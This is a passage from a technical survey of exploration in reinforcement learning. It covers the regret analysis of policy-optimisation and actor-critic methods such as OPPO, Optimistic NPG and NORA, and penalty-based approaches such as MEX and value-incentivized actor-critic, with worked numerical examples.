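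In simulations on a ten-dimensional ball, $\alpha_0/4$ gave the lowest regret of the six weights tested, about 40% lower than the valid weight $\alpha_0$, even though its ellipsoid did not contain the true parameter in about three quarters of the rounds. The theoretical bound does not predict the best weight, since it is smallest at $\alpha_0$ and about twice as large at $\alpha_0/4$.

When the action set has corners, a small bonus can lead to linear regret. Ben Yahmed and colleagues consider a diamond in the plane with corners at $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm\tfrac12)$, and the true parameter $(\tfrac14,1)$. The best corner is $(0,\tfrac12)$, with a reward of 1/2, while $(1,0)$ gives 1/4. For any $\alpha\le3/16$ and suitable noise, with probability above 0.49 the agent plays only the corners $(\pm1,0)$ and its regret is at least $K/4$. Both corners have a second coordinate of zero, so the agent's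 estimate of the parameter's second coordinate stays at zero, and the bonus for the best corner, at most 0.094, is too small to make the agent play it.

The theorem also does not cover finite action sets, because their convex hulls always have corners. It does not cover problems with more than one step either.

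## Policy optimisation and actor-critic methods

Bonus-based algorithms play the greedy policy of their value estimates, so a small change in an estimate can switch the agent from one action to another. Policy optimisation instead changes the policy gradually. Most policy optimisation methods are actor-critic methods, in which the actor is the current policy and the critic is a value estimate used to improve it. The best-known example is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which engineers use to train robots, game-playing agents and language models.

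### The mirror-descent update

Let $f^k$ be the critic in episode $k$. The actor multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with the critic's value and then rescales:

$$\pi_h^{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_h^k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta f_h^k(s,a)}.$$

The new policy maximises the critic's expected value minus $1/\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy, so a small learning rate $\eta$ keeps the two policies close. This update is a mirror-descent step. For softmax policies it coincides with the natural policy gradient, and PPO approximates it. Suppose the actor starts with equal probabilities for two actions, the critic always values the first action 1 higher than the second, and $\eta=0.1$. The probability of the first action is then 0.525 after one update and 0.993 after fifty.

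The update comes with a guarantee at every state $s$. For any sequence of critics with values between 0 and $H$,

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_af_h^k(s,a)\big(\pi_h^\star(a\mid s)-\pi_h^k(a\mid s)\big)\le\frac{\log A}{\eta}+\frac{\eta H^2K}{2}.$$

The divergence of $\pi^\star$ from the actor is at most $\log A$ at the start. Each update lowers it by $\eta$ times the actor's shortfall relative to $\pi^\star$ under the current critic, up to an error of $\eta^2H^2/2$. Since the divergence cannot become negative, the shortfalls over $K$ updates sum to at most $\log A/\eta + \eta KH^2/2$. The best $\eta$ makes this bound $H\sqrt{2K\log A}$ for each step of the episode, and summing over the $H$ steps gives $H^2\sqrt{2K\log A}$.

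This bounds the shortfall according to the critic, and the critic may be wrong. For a policy $\pi$, let $\mathcal T_h^{\pi}f_{h+1}$ be the reward plus the expected value of $f_{h+1}$ at the next state when $\pi$ picks the next action. The regret of episode $k$ is then exactly

$$\sum_{h}\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}\Big[\sum_af_h^k(s_h,a)(\pi_h^\star-\pi_h^k)(a\mid s_h)\Big]+\sum_{h}\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}\big[\mathcal T_h^{\pi^k}f_{h+1}^k-f_h^k\big]+\sum_{h}\mathbb E_{\pi^k}\big[f_h^k-\mathcal T_h^{\pi^k}f_{h+1}^k\big].$$

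The mirror-descent guarantee controls the first sum. The last sum contains the critic's overestimates in states that the agent visits, so new data correct them. The middle sum contains underestimates in states that the optimal policy visits but the agent may never reach. In the combination lock, for example, the critic stays at zero until the first success, so the first sum is zero and the updates leave the policy unchanged.

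Early guarantees for policy optimisation therefore assumed either access to a simulator or a bound on how much more often any policy visits a state than that state appears in the data. Both assumptions avoid the exploration problem because they imply that the data already cover the state space.

### Optimistic critics and policy covers

If the critic satisfies $f_h^k\ge\mathcal T_h^{\pi^k}f_{h+1}^k$ everywhere, the middle sum is at most zero and the coverage assumption is unnecessary. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) meets this condition by adding a bonus to the critic. Its algorithm, OPPO, has regret of order $dH^2\sqrt K$ in linear mixture models when each step's reward is at most 1. This bound is larger than UCRL-VTR's by a factor of $\sqrt H$, but OPPO allows different transitions at every step. OPPO also runs in polynomial time,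 because it replaces optimistic planning with one bonus and one policy update per step.

The same bound holds if an adversary picks new rewards for every episode, provided the agent sees the whole reward function afterwards. Regret then compares the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Greedy policies can fail in this setting. If two actions swap rewards of 1 and 0 every episode, an agent that chooses whichever action was better in the last episode always gets 0, while either fixed action averages 1/2. The mirror-descent guarantee holds for any sequence of critics, so it covers this case.

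*PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) explores with a policy cover, a growing collection of learned policies. The agent starts its policy-gradient training from states that the cover reaches, receives a bonus for directions of the feature space that the cover rarely visits, and adds the resulting policy to the collection. In linear MDPs, the method needs polynomially many samples and polynomial time. It also tolerates some kinds of model error that are small on average but large in a few states. But its sample complexity is of order $d^3H^{15}\log A/\varepsilon^{11}$. Zanette and co-authors (2021) reduced the dependence on $\varepsilon$ to $1/\varepsilon^3$ with a much more complicated algorithm.

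### Optimistic Natural Policy Gradient

*Optimistic Natural Policy Gradient* (Liu, Weisz and colleagues, 2023) obtains a better rate with a simpler method. The agent plays its current policy for a batch of $N$ episodes, then takes $m$ mirror-descent steps, each using an optimistic critic computed from that batch alone. It then discards the batch and collects a new one, much as PPO does. After $J$ steps in total, it returns one of its policies at random.

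The mirror-descent guarantee requires $J$ of order $H^4\log A/\varepsilon^2$, and an accurate critic requires $N$ of order $L/\varepsilon^2$, where $L$ measures how hard it is to evaluate a policy. The total is $JN/m$ episodes, which is of order $LH^4/\varepsilon^4$ when every update uses a new batch. Liu and colleagues describe this as the first polynomial guarantee for a purely on-policy method, which learns only from its current policy's data.

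The agent can safely reuse a batch as long as the policy has barely changed. One update changes the probability of any action by a factor of at most $e^{\eta H}$, so $m$ updates change the probability of a whole episode's actions by at most $e^{m\eta H^2}$. For $m=1/(\eta H^2)$ this factor is at most $e$, so the old batch still covers what the new policy does. With the recommended $\eta$ of order $\varepsilon/H^3$, the agent can make $H/\varepsilon$ updates per batch, which lowers the total to order $LH^3/\varepsilon^3$. For $H=10$, ten actions, $\varepsilon=1$ and constants of 1, the agent makes about 23,000 updates with 2,300 batches.

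Tan and colleagues suspect that the true rate is $1/\varepsilon^4$ even with reuse, because later policies depend on the batch used to evaluate them. The tabular version avoids this dependence by splitting each batch into $H$ parts and estimating step $h$ from part $h$ only. The values and policies at later steps then depend only on the later parts of the current batch, so they are independent of part $h$.

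Here is how the methods compare in linear MDPs, leaving out $H$, constants and logarithms:

| Method | Episodes to an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy | For $d=100$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC-PG | $d^3/\varepsilon^{11}$ | $10^{17}$ | yes |
| Zanette and co-authors, 2021 | $d^3/\varepsilon^3$ | $10^9$ | yes |
| Optimistic NPG, on-policy | $d^2/\varepsilon^4$ | $10^8$ | yes |
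| Optimistic NPG with reuse | $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ | $10^7$ | yes |
| LSVI-UCB | $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^8$ | yes |
| ELEANOR | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^6$ | no |

Optimistic NPG with reuse needs fewer episodes than LSVI-UCB when $\varepsilon$ is above $1/d$, and more when it is below.

### The growing policy class

To reach $1/\varepsilon^2$, or regret of order $\sqrt K$, an agent would have to keep all its data. Its confidence bounds then run into a new problem. GOLF's regression targets, $r_h+\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a')$, depend only on the candidate. A critic for the current policy instead uses the targets

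$$r_h+\sum_{a'}\pi_{h+1}^k(a'\mid s_{h+1})\,f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a'),$$

and the agent computed $\pi^k$ from the same data. The confidence bound must therefore hold for every policy that the algorithm could have produced.

The set of possible policies grows with each new critic. Starting from the uniform policy, $\pi_h^k$ is proportional to $\exp(\eta\sum_{i<k}f_h^i)$, so describing it can require all the earlier critics. Tan and colleagues bound the log covering number of the policies by the sum of the critics' log covering numbers. For a class of a million functions, one critic adds about 14 to this sum, and a million critics add about 14 million. The confidence radius $\beta$ then grows in proportion to $K$, so a regret bound of order $\sqrt{dK\beta}$ is linear in $K$ and no better than the trivial bound.

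The problem disappears if clipping any critics in the class to the range from 0 to $H$ and then averaging them always gives another function in the class. The sum in the exponent is then a multiple of a single critic in the class. Tables of values have this property. Linear functions do not, because clipping can make them nonlinear. Random forests of 500 trees do not either, because averaging two of them gives a forest of 1,000 trees.

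OPPO avoids this problem because a linear mixture model has only $d$ unknown weights, which the agent can estimate from value functions fixed before each episode. This is not possible in linear MDPs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) extends optimistic PPO to them, but Tan and colleagues list its sample complexity as order $1/\varepsilon^4$. In 2024 Sherman and co-authors, and separately Cassel and Rosenberg, reached $\sqrt K$ regret by avoiding clipping, using techniques that rely on linearity. Sherman and co-authors' algorithm explores without rewards before learning, while Cassel and Rosenberg's shrinks the features in poorly explored directions. Cassel and Rosenberg's bound is of order $\sqrt{dH^5K\log A}+d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K$, and its second term equals the bound for LSVI-UCB.

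### NORA

For general function classes, Tan and colleagues first considered updating the critic less often. This fails if the critic estimates the value of the current policy, because the actor keeps changing between critic updates. A critic that was optimistic for the old policy may not be optimistic for the new one, and the regret bound becomes linear.

Their algorithm NORA (No-regret Optimistic Rare-switching Actor-critic) combines three changes:

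- The critic estimates $Q^\star$ instead of the current policy's value. NORA uses GOLF's confidence set, whose targets do not involve the actor, so $\beta$ depends only on the candidates and their Bellman backups.
- NORA keeps its critic until the critic's excess loss at some step exceeds $5H^2\beta$. This happens at most about $dH\log K$ times, where $d$ is the Bellman eluder dimension over single state-action pairs. For $d=20$, $H=10$ and a million episodes, that is about 2,800 updates.
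- After each critic update, NORA resets the actor to the uniform policy.

A critic with $f_h\ge\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$ is optimistic for every actor, because the maximum over next actions is at least the average under any policy. However, the critic's values are based on greedy actions from the next step on, while the actor still plays other actions. The reset keeps this mismatch small. After $j$ updates since the reset, the actor is proportional to $e^{\eta jf}$, so its expected value under the critic is at most $\log A/(\eta j)$ below the greedy action's. Without a reset, updates under the new critic would first have to cancel those made under the old one. If the old critic valued one action 0.5 above another for 10,000 episodes and the new critic reverses that gap, the actor would need 10,000 more episodes to make the two equally likely.

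When each step's reward is at most 1, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{dH^5K\log K\log A}+dH^3\log K+\sqrt{\beta H^4K\,\mathrm{SEC}},$$

where SEC is the sequential extrapolation coefficient, at most of order $d\log K$. The last term comes from the critic. GOLF's bound for total reward at most 1 is $H\sqrt{dK\beta}$, and multiplying by $H$ gives $\sqrt{\beta H^4dK}$, so the two agree up to the factor $\log K$. The first term is the cost of the actor. GOLF has no such term because it plays the greedy policy immediately. NORA therefore shows that an actor-critic method can have $\sqrt K$ regret with general function classes, but the actor does not reduce the number of episodes.

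The proof has a gap because it treats NORA's critic as a member of $\mathcal F$, which it need not be. NORA takes the largest value in the confidence set separately for each state and action, so the values may come from different candidates. If one candidate assigns $(1,0)$ to the two actions at a state and another assigns $(0,1)$, the critic is $(1,1)$, which need not be in the class, and completeness then does not guarantee that its Bellman backup is in $\mathcal F$. Choosing a single candidate by its value at the start state, as GOLF does, avoids this problem. The regret of an episode is then at most the candidate's Bellman errors under $\pi^k$ plus the actor's shortfall from the greedy policy.

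Adding an actor does not make the computation easy. NORA builds fewer confidence sets than GOLF but still maximises over them, and Tan and colleagues call it computationally inefficient in general. In their Tetris experiment, which has linear structure, they replaced this search with LSVI-UCB bonuses, and NORA did slightly worse than a version of LSVI-UCB with rare updates. Value-incentivized actor-critic methods replace the constrained search with a penalty.

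### Offline data in place of optimism

Optimism is necessary only to control the middle sum in the regret, which adds up the underestimates along the optimal policy's path. Data from that path would also control this sum. Tan and colleagues use this fact in a hybrid algorithm that starts with $N_{\mathrm{off}}$ offline episodes from a distribution $\mu$. The algorithm fits the critic to the offline and online data together, with one ordinary regression per step, and never searches a confidence set. It keeps NORA's rare updates and resets.

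The offline data must cover the optimal policy in the sense that

$$c^\star=\max_h\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\big(\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[f_h-\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}]\big)^2}{\mathbb E_\mu\big[(f_h-\mathcal T_hf_{h+1})^2\big]}$$

is finite. They need not cover what other policies do. The regression keeps the mean squared Bellman error under $\mu$ at order $H^2\beta/N_{\mathrm{off}}$, so the average error under $\pi^\star$ is at most of order $H\sqrt{c^\star\beta/N_{\mathrm{off}}}$ at each step. Over $H$ steps and $K$ episodes, this adds

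$$H^2K\sqrt{c^\star\beta/N_{\mathrm{off}}}$$

to NORA's bound. The total stays at order $\sqrt K$ if the number of offline episodes grows in proportion to $K$. With $H=10$, $c^\star=5$, $\beta=47$ and constants of 1, about 2.4 million offline episodes bring the added regret down to 1 per episode, out of a possible 10.

This variant is oracle-efficient, but it must be given data that already contain good behaviour. Tan and colleagues also tested a neural network version on a simulated maze task, where it outperformed Cal-QL, an established hybrid method. That version omitted the resets and took the best of ten sampled actions, which brings back some optimism.

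### Policies with a fixed number of parameters

Lin, Asad and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, stop the policy class from growing by returning the actor to a small parametric class after each update. Their policies are proportional to $e^{x(s,a)^\top\theta_h}$, where $x$ is a vector of $d_x$ known policy features. A mirror-descent step would change the exponent to $x^\top\theta_h+\eta f_h$, which may not be linear in $x$. The agent therefore fits a new $\theta_h$ to these exponents by least squares, using state-action pairs chosen in advance to cover the feature space. A set of at most $d_x(d_x+1)/2$ pairs is enough.

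The log covering number of the policies is now of order $d_x$, up to logarithms, however many updates the agent makes. The agent also no longer has to store and evaluate its old critics each time it acts. For the critic, Lin and colleagues use Langevin sampling and take the maximum of about $d$ samples, which makes it optimistic with high probability. An agent that keeps all its data needs

$$\frac{(d^4+d^2d_x)H^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

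episodes, up to logarithms, and the on-policy version needs order $d^4H^8/\varepsilon^4$.

Both guarantees hold only up to the projection error, which can be large. If the policy features can match every critic to within $b$, and the least-squares fit is exact, the projection adds at most about $2H(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,b$ to the regret of each episode. For $H=10$, $d_x=100$ and $b=0.01$, this bound is 2.2, where the maximum possible regret per episode is 10, and more data does not reduce it. The critics are clipped maxima of linear functions, so features that represent them well may need to be much richer than the MDP's features. In Atari experiments with neural networks, which the theory does not cover, the method performed comparably to PPO and the value-based method DQN.

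### Actor-critic methods with learned models

Fitting a model to observed next states avoids policy-dependent targets. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Breaking the Computational Barrier* for low-rank MDPs, whose transition probabilities have the form $\phi_h(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s')$ as in a linear MDP, but with unknown features $\phi_h$. They measure computation in calls to a supervised-learning routine for three tasks. Evaluating a policy in a given model reduces to regression with an error tolerance of order $\varepsilon^2/H$. The best known reduction for finding the best policy in the model needs a tolerance that shrinks exponentially with $H$. The best known reduction for optimistic planning over a set of models needs such a tolerance and also a number of calls exponential in $d^2$. These are upper bounds, so better reductions may exist.

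Their algorithm uses only policy evaluation, with values clipped at the number of remaining steps. In each iteration it fits a model by maximum likelihood, computes a bonus from the learned features, and works backwards from the last step, evaluating the later policy and then improving the current step. It then collects $H-1$ episodes, each of which follows the new policy up to some step and takes two random actions. For a class of $|\Theta|$ models and per-step rewards of at most 1, it finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy in about

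$$\frac{H^5d^3A^2\log|\Theta|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, a factor of $d$ fewer than the previous best. The number of supervised-learning calls is of order $H^2$ per iteration.

This does not contradict the cryptographic hardness result for block MDPs, a special case of low-rank MDPs, because the likelihood fit relates successive observations instead of predicting a label from a single observation.

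The algorithm also needs a distribution $\rho$ from which it can sample states and actions for its regressions. In every learned model, the optimal policy's state distribution, combined with a random action, must not exceed $\rho$ by more than a factor of $C$. This factor does not affect the number of real episodes, but a large $C$ can require a lot of computation. For $C=100$, $H=10$, ten actions and $\varepsilon=1$, each regression must come within about $6\times10^{-12}$ of the best possible squared error. If this excess error is inversely proportional to the number of simulated samples, each regression needs on the order of $10^{11}$ samples or more. When states are images, a uniform $\rho$ could make $C$ extremely large.

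The actor analysed in the proof is also greedy within each learned model. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the same rate holds for an actor that carries its policy from one iteration to the next by mirror descent. In their experiments, they added learned features to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep learning method. On the simulated robot Ant, the features raised the average return from 2,081 to 2,701, but adding the exploration bonus lowered it to 1,910.

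*Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* does keep the mirror-descent actor. In a contextual MDP, the agent sees a context before each episode, such as a patient's profile, and the context determines the rewards and transitions. Each context has the same $S$ states and $A$ actions, but there may be far too many contexts to learn each separately. The agent fits one function to the losses by least squares and another to the transitions by maximum likelihood. If the classes $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal P$ contain the true functions, contexts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and each step's loss is at most 1, the regret is of order

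$$H^4\sqrt{SAK\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal P|)},$$

up to logarithms in $K$ and $H$. This matches a known lower bound except for a factor of $H^{3.5}$, and it requires neither a bounded eluder dimension nor any assumption that all states are easy to reach. But with $S=100$, $A=10$, $H=10$, a million functions in each class and constants of 1, it falls below the trivial bound $HK$ only after about $3\times10^{10}$ episodes.

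The bonus depends on how often the agent's past policies would have visited each state and action in the current context. The agent estimates these visits with its learned models, so when a new context arrives, it must recompute all its past policies for that context and evaluate them in each successive model. This takes about $k^2/2$ evaluations in episode $k$ and roughly $K^3/6$ over $K$ episodes, or $1.7\times10^{11}$ for 10,000 episodes. Each evaluation takes polynomial time, so the algorithm is oracle-efficient, but the growing computation per episode makes long runs impractical.

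## Replacing the constraint with a penalty

GOLF drops a candidate as soon as its excess loss exceeds the radius $\beta$, regardless of its predicted return. A softer rule scores every candidate by its predicted return minus a multiple of its loss, and follows the one with the highest score. This rule doesn't require searching a confidence set, and a gradient method can try to raise the score in small steps.

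### Reward-biased estimation and MEX

The idea comes from adaptive control, where an agent that always acts on the best-fitting model can get stuck with a wrong one. The wrong model may correctly predict everything that happens under the policy the agent derives from it, so the agent never sees evidence against it. In 1982 Kumar and Becker proposed biasing maximum likelihood estimation towards models in which the agent could do well. If several models fit the data equally well, the agent then chooses the one with the highest achievable reward, as it would under optimism.

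Kumar and Becker proved only that their method works in the limit of infinite data. Since 2020, other researchers have obtained guarantees for reward-biased estimation in bandits, tabular MDPs and linear control problems. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*, extend the approach to general function classes. In episode $k$, their algorithm MEX picks

$$f^k\in\arg\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big\{\max_af_1(s_1,a)-\eta\,L^{k-1}(f)\Big\},$$

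where $L^{k-1}(f)$ is GOLF's excess loss on the first $k-1$ episodes, summed over the steps. The agent plays the greedy policy of $f^k$, adds the new data and repeats. The weight $\eta>0$ is the same in every episode. With a class of models, MEX uses the negative log-likelihood as the loss and maximises over the model and the policy together. The score closely resembles the logarithm of a feel-good posterior weight, but MEX takes the top candidate instead of drawing one at random.

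### The three candidates again

In the earlier example with three candidates, action 1 gives a reward of 0.5 and action 2 gives 0.7. The candidate $f^{(2)}$ predicts 0.9 for action 2, $f^{(3)}$ predicts 0.8 for action 1, and $f^{(1)}$ is correct. With $\eta=0.1$, the scores of $f^{(2)}$, $f^{(3)}$ and $f^{(1)}$ start at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, respectively.

MEX begins with $f^{(2)}$ and plays action 2. Each play adds 0.04 to the loss of $f^{(2)}$, which lowers its score by 0.004. After 25 plays the score is 0.8, equal to that of $f^{(3)}$. MEX then switches between the two candidates, because testing one lowers its score below the other's. Each play of action 1 lowers the score of $f^{(3)}$ by 0.009, so it falls below 0.7 after twelve plays. MEX then stops selecting $f^{(3)}$, with a total regret of $12\times0.2=2.4$.

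| Candidate | Predicted reward above 0.7 | Loss limit, GOLF with $\beta=2$ | Loss limit, MEX with $\eta=0.1$ | Plays, GOLF | Plays, MEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f^{(2)}$ | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 51 | 50 |
| $f^{(3)}$ | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 23 | 12 |

GOLF sets the same loss limit for both candidates. MEX drops a candidate when the penalty outweighs its extra predicted reward, so its loss limit is that extra reward divided by $\eta$. This limit is lower for $f^{(3)}$, which has less extra predicted reward, so MEX drops it sooner.

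If a candidate overestimates the value of the action it plays by $\epsilon$, its loss grows by $\epsilon^2 per play. The true function overtakes it once the loss reaches $\epsilon/\eta$, if not before. That takes at most about $1/(\eta\epsilon)$ plays, each adding at most $\epsilon$ to the regret. The candidate therefore adds at most about $1/\eta$ to the regret in total, whatever the size of its error. A larger $\eta$ lowers this bound.

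When rewards are noisy, a large $\eta$ can also stop the agent from being optimistic. Suppose noise gives the true function an excess loss of 3. With $\eta=0.1$, its score falls from 0.7 to 0.4, below that of a candidate that predicts only 0.5 but fits perfectly. With this excess loss, the agent's prediction can be at most 0.3 too low. MEX also never rejects a candidate permanently, so the true function can regain the highest score when the noise averages out. In GOLF, a radius that is too small can exclude the true function.

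### Balancing the two costs

Liu and colleagues use these two quantities to bound the regret. The predicted return is $V_f=\max_af_1(s_1,a)$, and $E_k$ is the sum of the expected squared Bellman errors of $f^k$ under all earlier policies. The regret of episode $k$ is the sum of $V^\star-V_{f^k}$ and $V_{f^k}-V^{\pi^k}$, with all values taken at the start state.

For the first part, compare the scores. $Q^\star$ is in the class and $f^k$ has the highest score, so

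$$V^\star-V_{f^k}\le\eta\big(L^{k-1}(Q^\star)-L^{k-1}(f^k)\big).$$

By the same concentration argument as for GOLF, the excess loss of $Q^\star$ is at most order $\beta$, and the excess loss of $f^k$ is at least about $E_k$ minus order $\beta$. Ignoring constants, the first part is therefore at most $\eta\beta-\eta E_k$.

The second part is the gap between predicted and actual returns. By the definition of the generalized eluder coefficient $d$, these gaps sum to at most $\sqrt{d\sum_kE_k}$, up to lower-order terms. Since $\sqrt{xy}\le\eta x+y/(4\eta)$ for any nonnegative $x$ and $y$,

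$$\sum_{k=1}^K\big(V_{f^k}-V^{\pi^k}\big)\le\eta\sum_{k=1}^KE_k+\frac{d}{4\eta}.$$

When we add the two parts, the terms with $E_k$ cancel:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)\lesssim\eta\beta K+\frac{d}{4\eta}.$$

GOLF's proof requires every $E_k$ to be small. MEX may choose a candidate that fits past data poorly, but only if its predicted return is high enough to offset the penalty. MEX's proof subtracts the excess predicted return from the regret bound.

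The first term grows with $\eta$ and the second shrinks. They are equal at $\eta=\tfrac12\sqrt{d/(\beta K)}$, which gives regret of order

$$\sqrt{d\beta K},\qquad\beta=H\log(HK/\delta)+\log|\mathcal F|,$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, when the total reward per episode is at most 1. For value classes, the theorem assumes realizability and completeness, as GOLF's does. Model classes need only realizability. The coefficient $d$ covers all steps together, so in a linear MDP it is about $H$ times the number of features.

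Suppose $d=200$, $H=10$, $\delta=0.05$, and there are a million candidates and a million episodes, with all remaining constants set to 1. Then $\beta$ is about 205, the best $\eta$ is about 0.0005 and the bound is 0.20 per episode. Setting $\eta$ too large or too small by a factor of two raises the bound by only a quarter, and a factor of ten makes it about five times as large. But the best $\eta$ depends on $K$, so choosing it requires knowing roughly how many episodes the agent will play.

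When the agent has to explore with a separate policy, the bound covers only the greedy policies of the chosen candidates, as with optimistic planning over likelihood sets.

### Fixed weights and Lagrange multipliers

MEX looks like the standard way of removing a constraint, which is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier. For GOLF's problem, treating the total loss as a single constraint, this would mean solving

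$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big\{V_f-\lambda\big(L^{k-1}(f)-\beta\big)\Big\}.$$

The right multiplier depends on the data, so the agent would have to search for it again in every episode. Liu and colleagues stress that MEX avoids this search because it sets $\eta$ before the first episode.

The two problems can also have different solutions. Suppose three candidates have predicted returns of 0.7, 0.74 and 0.9 and losses of 0, 1.8 and 2.4. With $\beta=2$, the third candidate violates the constraint, so the second is the solution. With a penalty, the second beats the first only if the weight on the loss is below 0.022, and beats the third only if the weight is above 0.267. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a penalised search never picks the second candidate. This does not affect MEX's regret bound, because the proof does not use the constrained problem.

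A weight of zero makes the agent ignore its data, and an infinite weight makes it act on the best fit without deliberate exploration. Liu and colleagues note that in the second case MEX reduces to an ordinary actor-critic method.

### What the penalty leaves unsolved

The regret bound for MEX is a function of the number of episodes. It assumes that the agent finds the highest-scoring candidate in every episode, and does not account for the computation time this requires.

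If the agent finds a candidate in each episode $k$ whose score is within $\omega_k$ of the highest, the proof still works and the regret bound grows by $\sum_k\omega_k$. Small errors therefore add little to the bound, but a large error is hard to detect, as it is with gradient ascent on GOLF's problem.

A gradient method can easily stop at a local maximum, because the score is not concave. In the earlier convexity example, two candidates fit perfectly but their average does not. After 1,000 visits with $\eta=0.001$, the average has a penalty of 0.25. The method would have to cross this dip in the score to get from one candidate to the other, even if the other predicts a higher return. A penalty still gives the method a slope to follow everywhere, whereas a hard constraint only indicates that a candidate has failed.

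The model-free score also contains other optimisation problems. The loss includes the maximum over actions at every observed next state, which is expensive to compute when actions are continuous. It also subtracts the loss of the best fit, and this fit changes with the candidate. Written out in full, the problem is

$$\max_{f}\min_{g}\;\Big\{V_f-\eta\sum_h\big(L_h(f_h,f_{h+1})-L_h(g_h,f_{h+1})\big)\Big\},$$

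so MEX avoids the search for a multiplier but keeps an inner search for $g$. The likelihood version has no inner fit, but it must still plan in every model it considers.

A penalty cannot remove the worst-case hardness either. In the environments that Kane and colleagues built from satisfiability problems, a learner can use a separate model for each possible satisfying assignment. The Bellman rank is low, so model-based MEX needs only polynomially many episodes, provided its models also predict the rewards. A polynomial-time method for MEX's maximisation would therefore imply NP = RP, as with OLIVE.

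### Experiments on simulated robots

Liu and colleagues tested neural network versions of MEX in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In their sparse-reward tasks, a simulated robot earns a reward only when it reaches a target velocity or position. They averaged all results over five random seeds.

The model-free version adds a term to TD3, a standard actor-critic method. In the sparse-reward tasks, three robots had a target velocity of 3, and a fourth, the Ant, had to reach the point (2, 0). TD3 alone failed on many of these tasks, and adding the term improved performance significantly. The term also led to faster learning and higher returns on the standard tasks, where rewards are frequent.

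The objective behind these results differs from the one in the theorem. Using discounted rewards with discount factor $\gamma$, the critic minimises

$$\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(r+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]-\eta'\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}Q(s,a)-\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu}Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the stored data, $\pi$ is the current policy and $\mu$ picks actions uniformly at random. The weight $\eta'$ multiplies the value instead of the loss, so it corresponds to $1/\eta$. It was 0.001 on the sparse tasks and 0.0005 on the standard ones.

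This objective no longer subtracts the best fit, which probably matters little here because the simulator's physics are deterministic. It also evaluates the value term at all stored states instead of only the start state. The biggest change is that it subtracts the random policy's value. Liu and colleagues added this subtraction because rewarding high values directly could make training unstable. For further stability, they replaced that value with the logarithm of $\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$.

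Adding a constant to the values of all actions in a state doesn't change either version of the term. For example, if the policy always takes the first of two actions, values of $(5,3)$ and $(2,0)$ give the same bonus. In theory, MEX is optimistic because it rewards a higher predicted return, but this term only rewards a critic for assigning higher values to the current policy's actions than to others. The gains over TD3 are therefore weak evidence for the theory.

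The model-based experiments are a better test. In them, the learned model is trained to maximise its log-likelihood plus $\eta'$ times the predicted value of the current policy from the start states. The method is otherwise identical to MBPO, an established algorithm that trains a policy on data from a learned model. The weight $\eta'$ was 0.0001 on the two tasks with the Hopper robot and 0.001 on the rest. Adding the value term consistently improved on MBPO in sparse tasks with target velocities of 1 and 1.5. It also improved sample efficiency on the harder standard tasks, with little extra computation.

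### The Bellman equation as a constraint

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration from a Primal-Dual Lens*, argue that the changes to the model-free objective make it hard to isolate the benefit of MEX. They look for a similar objective that is easier to optimise, and start by deriving MEX from a different constrained problem. This problem maximises the predicted return subject to the Bellman equation $f_h=\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$ at every step, state and action, and has no confidence set.

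If $Q^\star$ is in the class, it is the only candidate that meets all these constraints. The agent cannot check them exactly, so Yang and colleagues give each one a multiplier $\lambda$ and add a cost $\tfrac b2\lambda^2$ that keeps the multipliers from growing without limit. For a single state and action with Bellman error $e=f_h-\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$, the multiplier then solves

$$\min_\lambda\Big\{-\lambda e+\frac b2\lambda^2\Big\}=-\frac{e^2}{2b},$$

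with the minimum at $\lambda=e/b$. The result is MEX's squared penalty with $\eta=1/(2b)$.

With real data, the agent sees a noisy target $y$ in place of $\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$. Substituting $\lambda=(f_h-g_h)/b$ gives

$$\lambda(y-f_h)+\frac b2\lambda^2=\frac{1}{2b}\Big[(y-g_h)^2-(y-f_h)^2\Big].$$

Minimising over the multipliers is now the same as finding the function $g_h$ that best fits the targets. This minimisation therefore produces the subtraction that GOLF and MEX use to cancel the variance of the next state.

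### Value-incentivized actor-critic

The maximum over next actions comes from the Bellman optimality equation. Yang and colleagues replace that equation with the one for a given policy, $f_h=\mathcal T_h^\pi f_{h+1}$, and optimise the policy as well. Their method, value-incentivized actor-critic (VAC), solves

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F,\;\pi\in\mathcal P}\Big\{\sum_a\pi_1(a\mid s_1)f_1(s_1,a)-\eta\,L^{k-1}(f,\pi)\Big\}$$

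before each episode. Here $\mathcal P$ is a class of policies, and the regression targets in $L^{k-1}$ average $f_{h+1}$ over the actions of $\pi$ instead of maximising it.

In practice the agent would alternate between fitting a critic that is biased towards high values, with the policy fixed, and improving the policy by gradient steps, with the critic fixed. Fitting the critic is easy for linear functions. The best fit is then an affine function of the next step's parameters, so the excess loss is a convex quadratic. The excess loss would not be a convex quadratic if the targets contained a maximum over actions, as they do in MEX.

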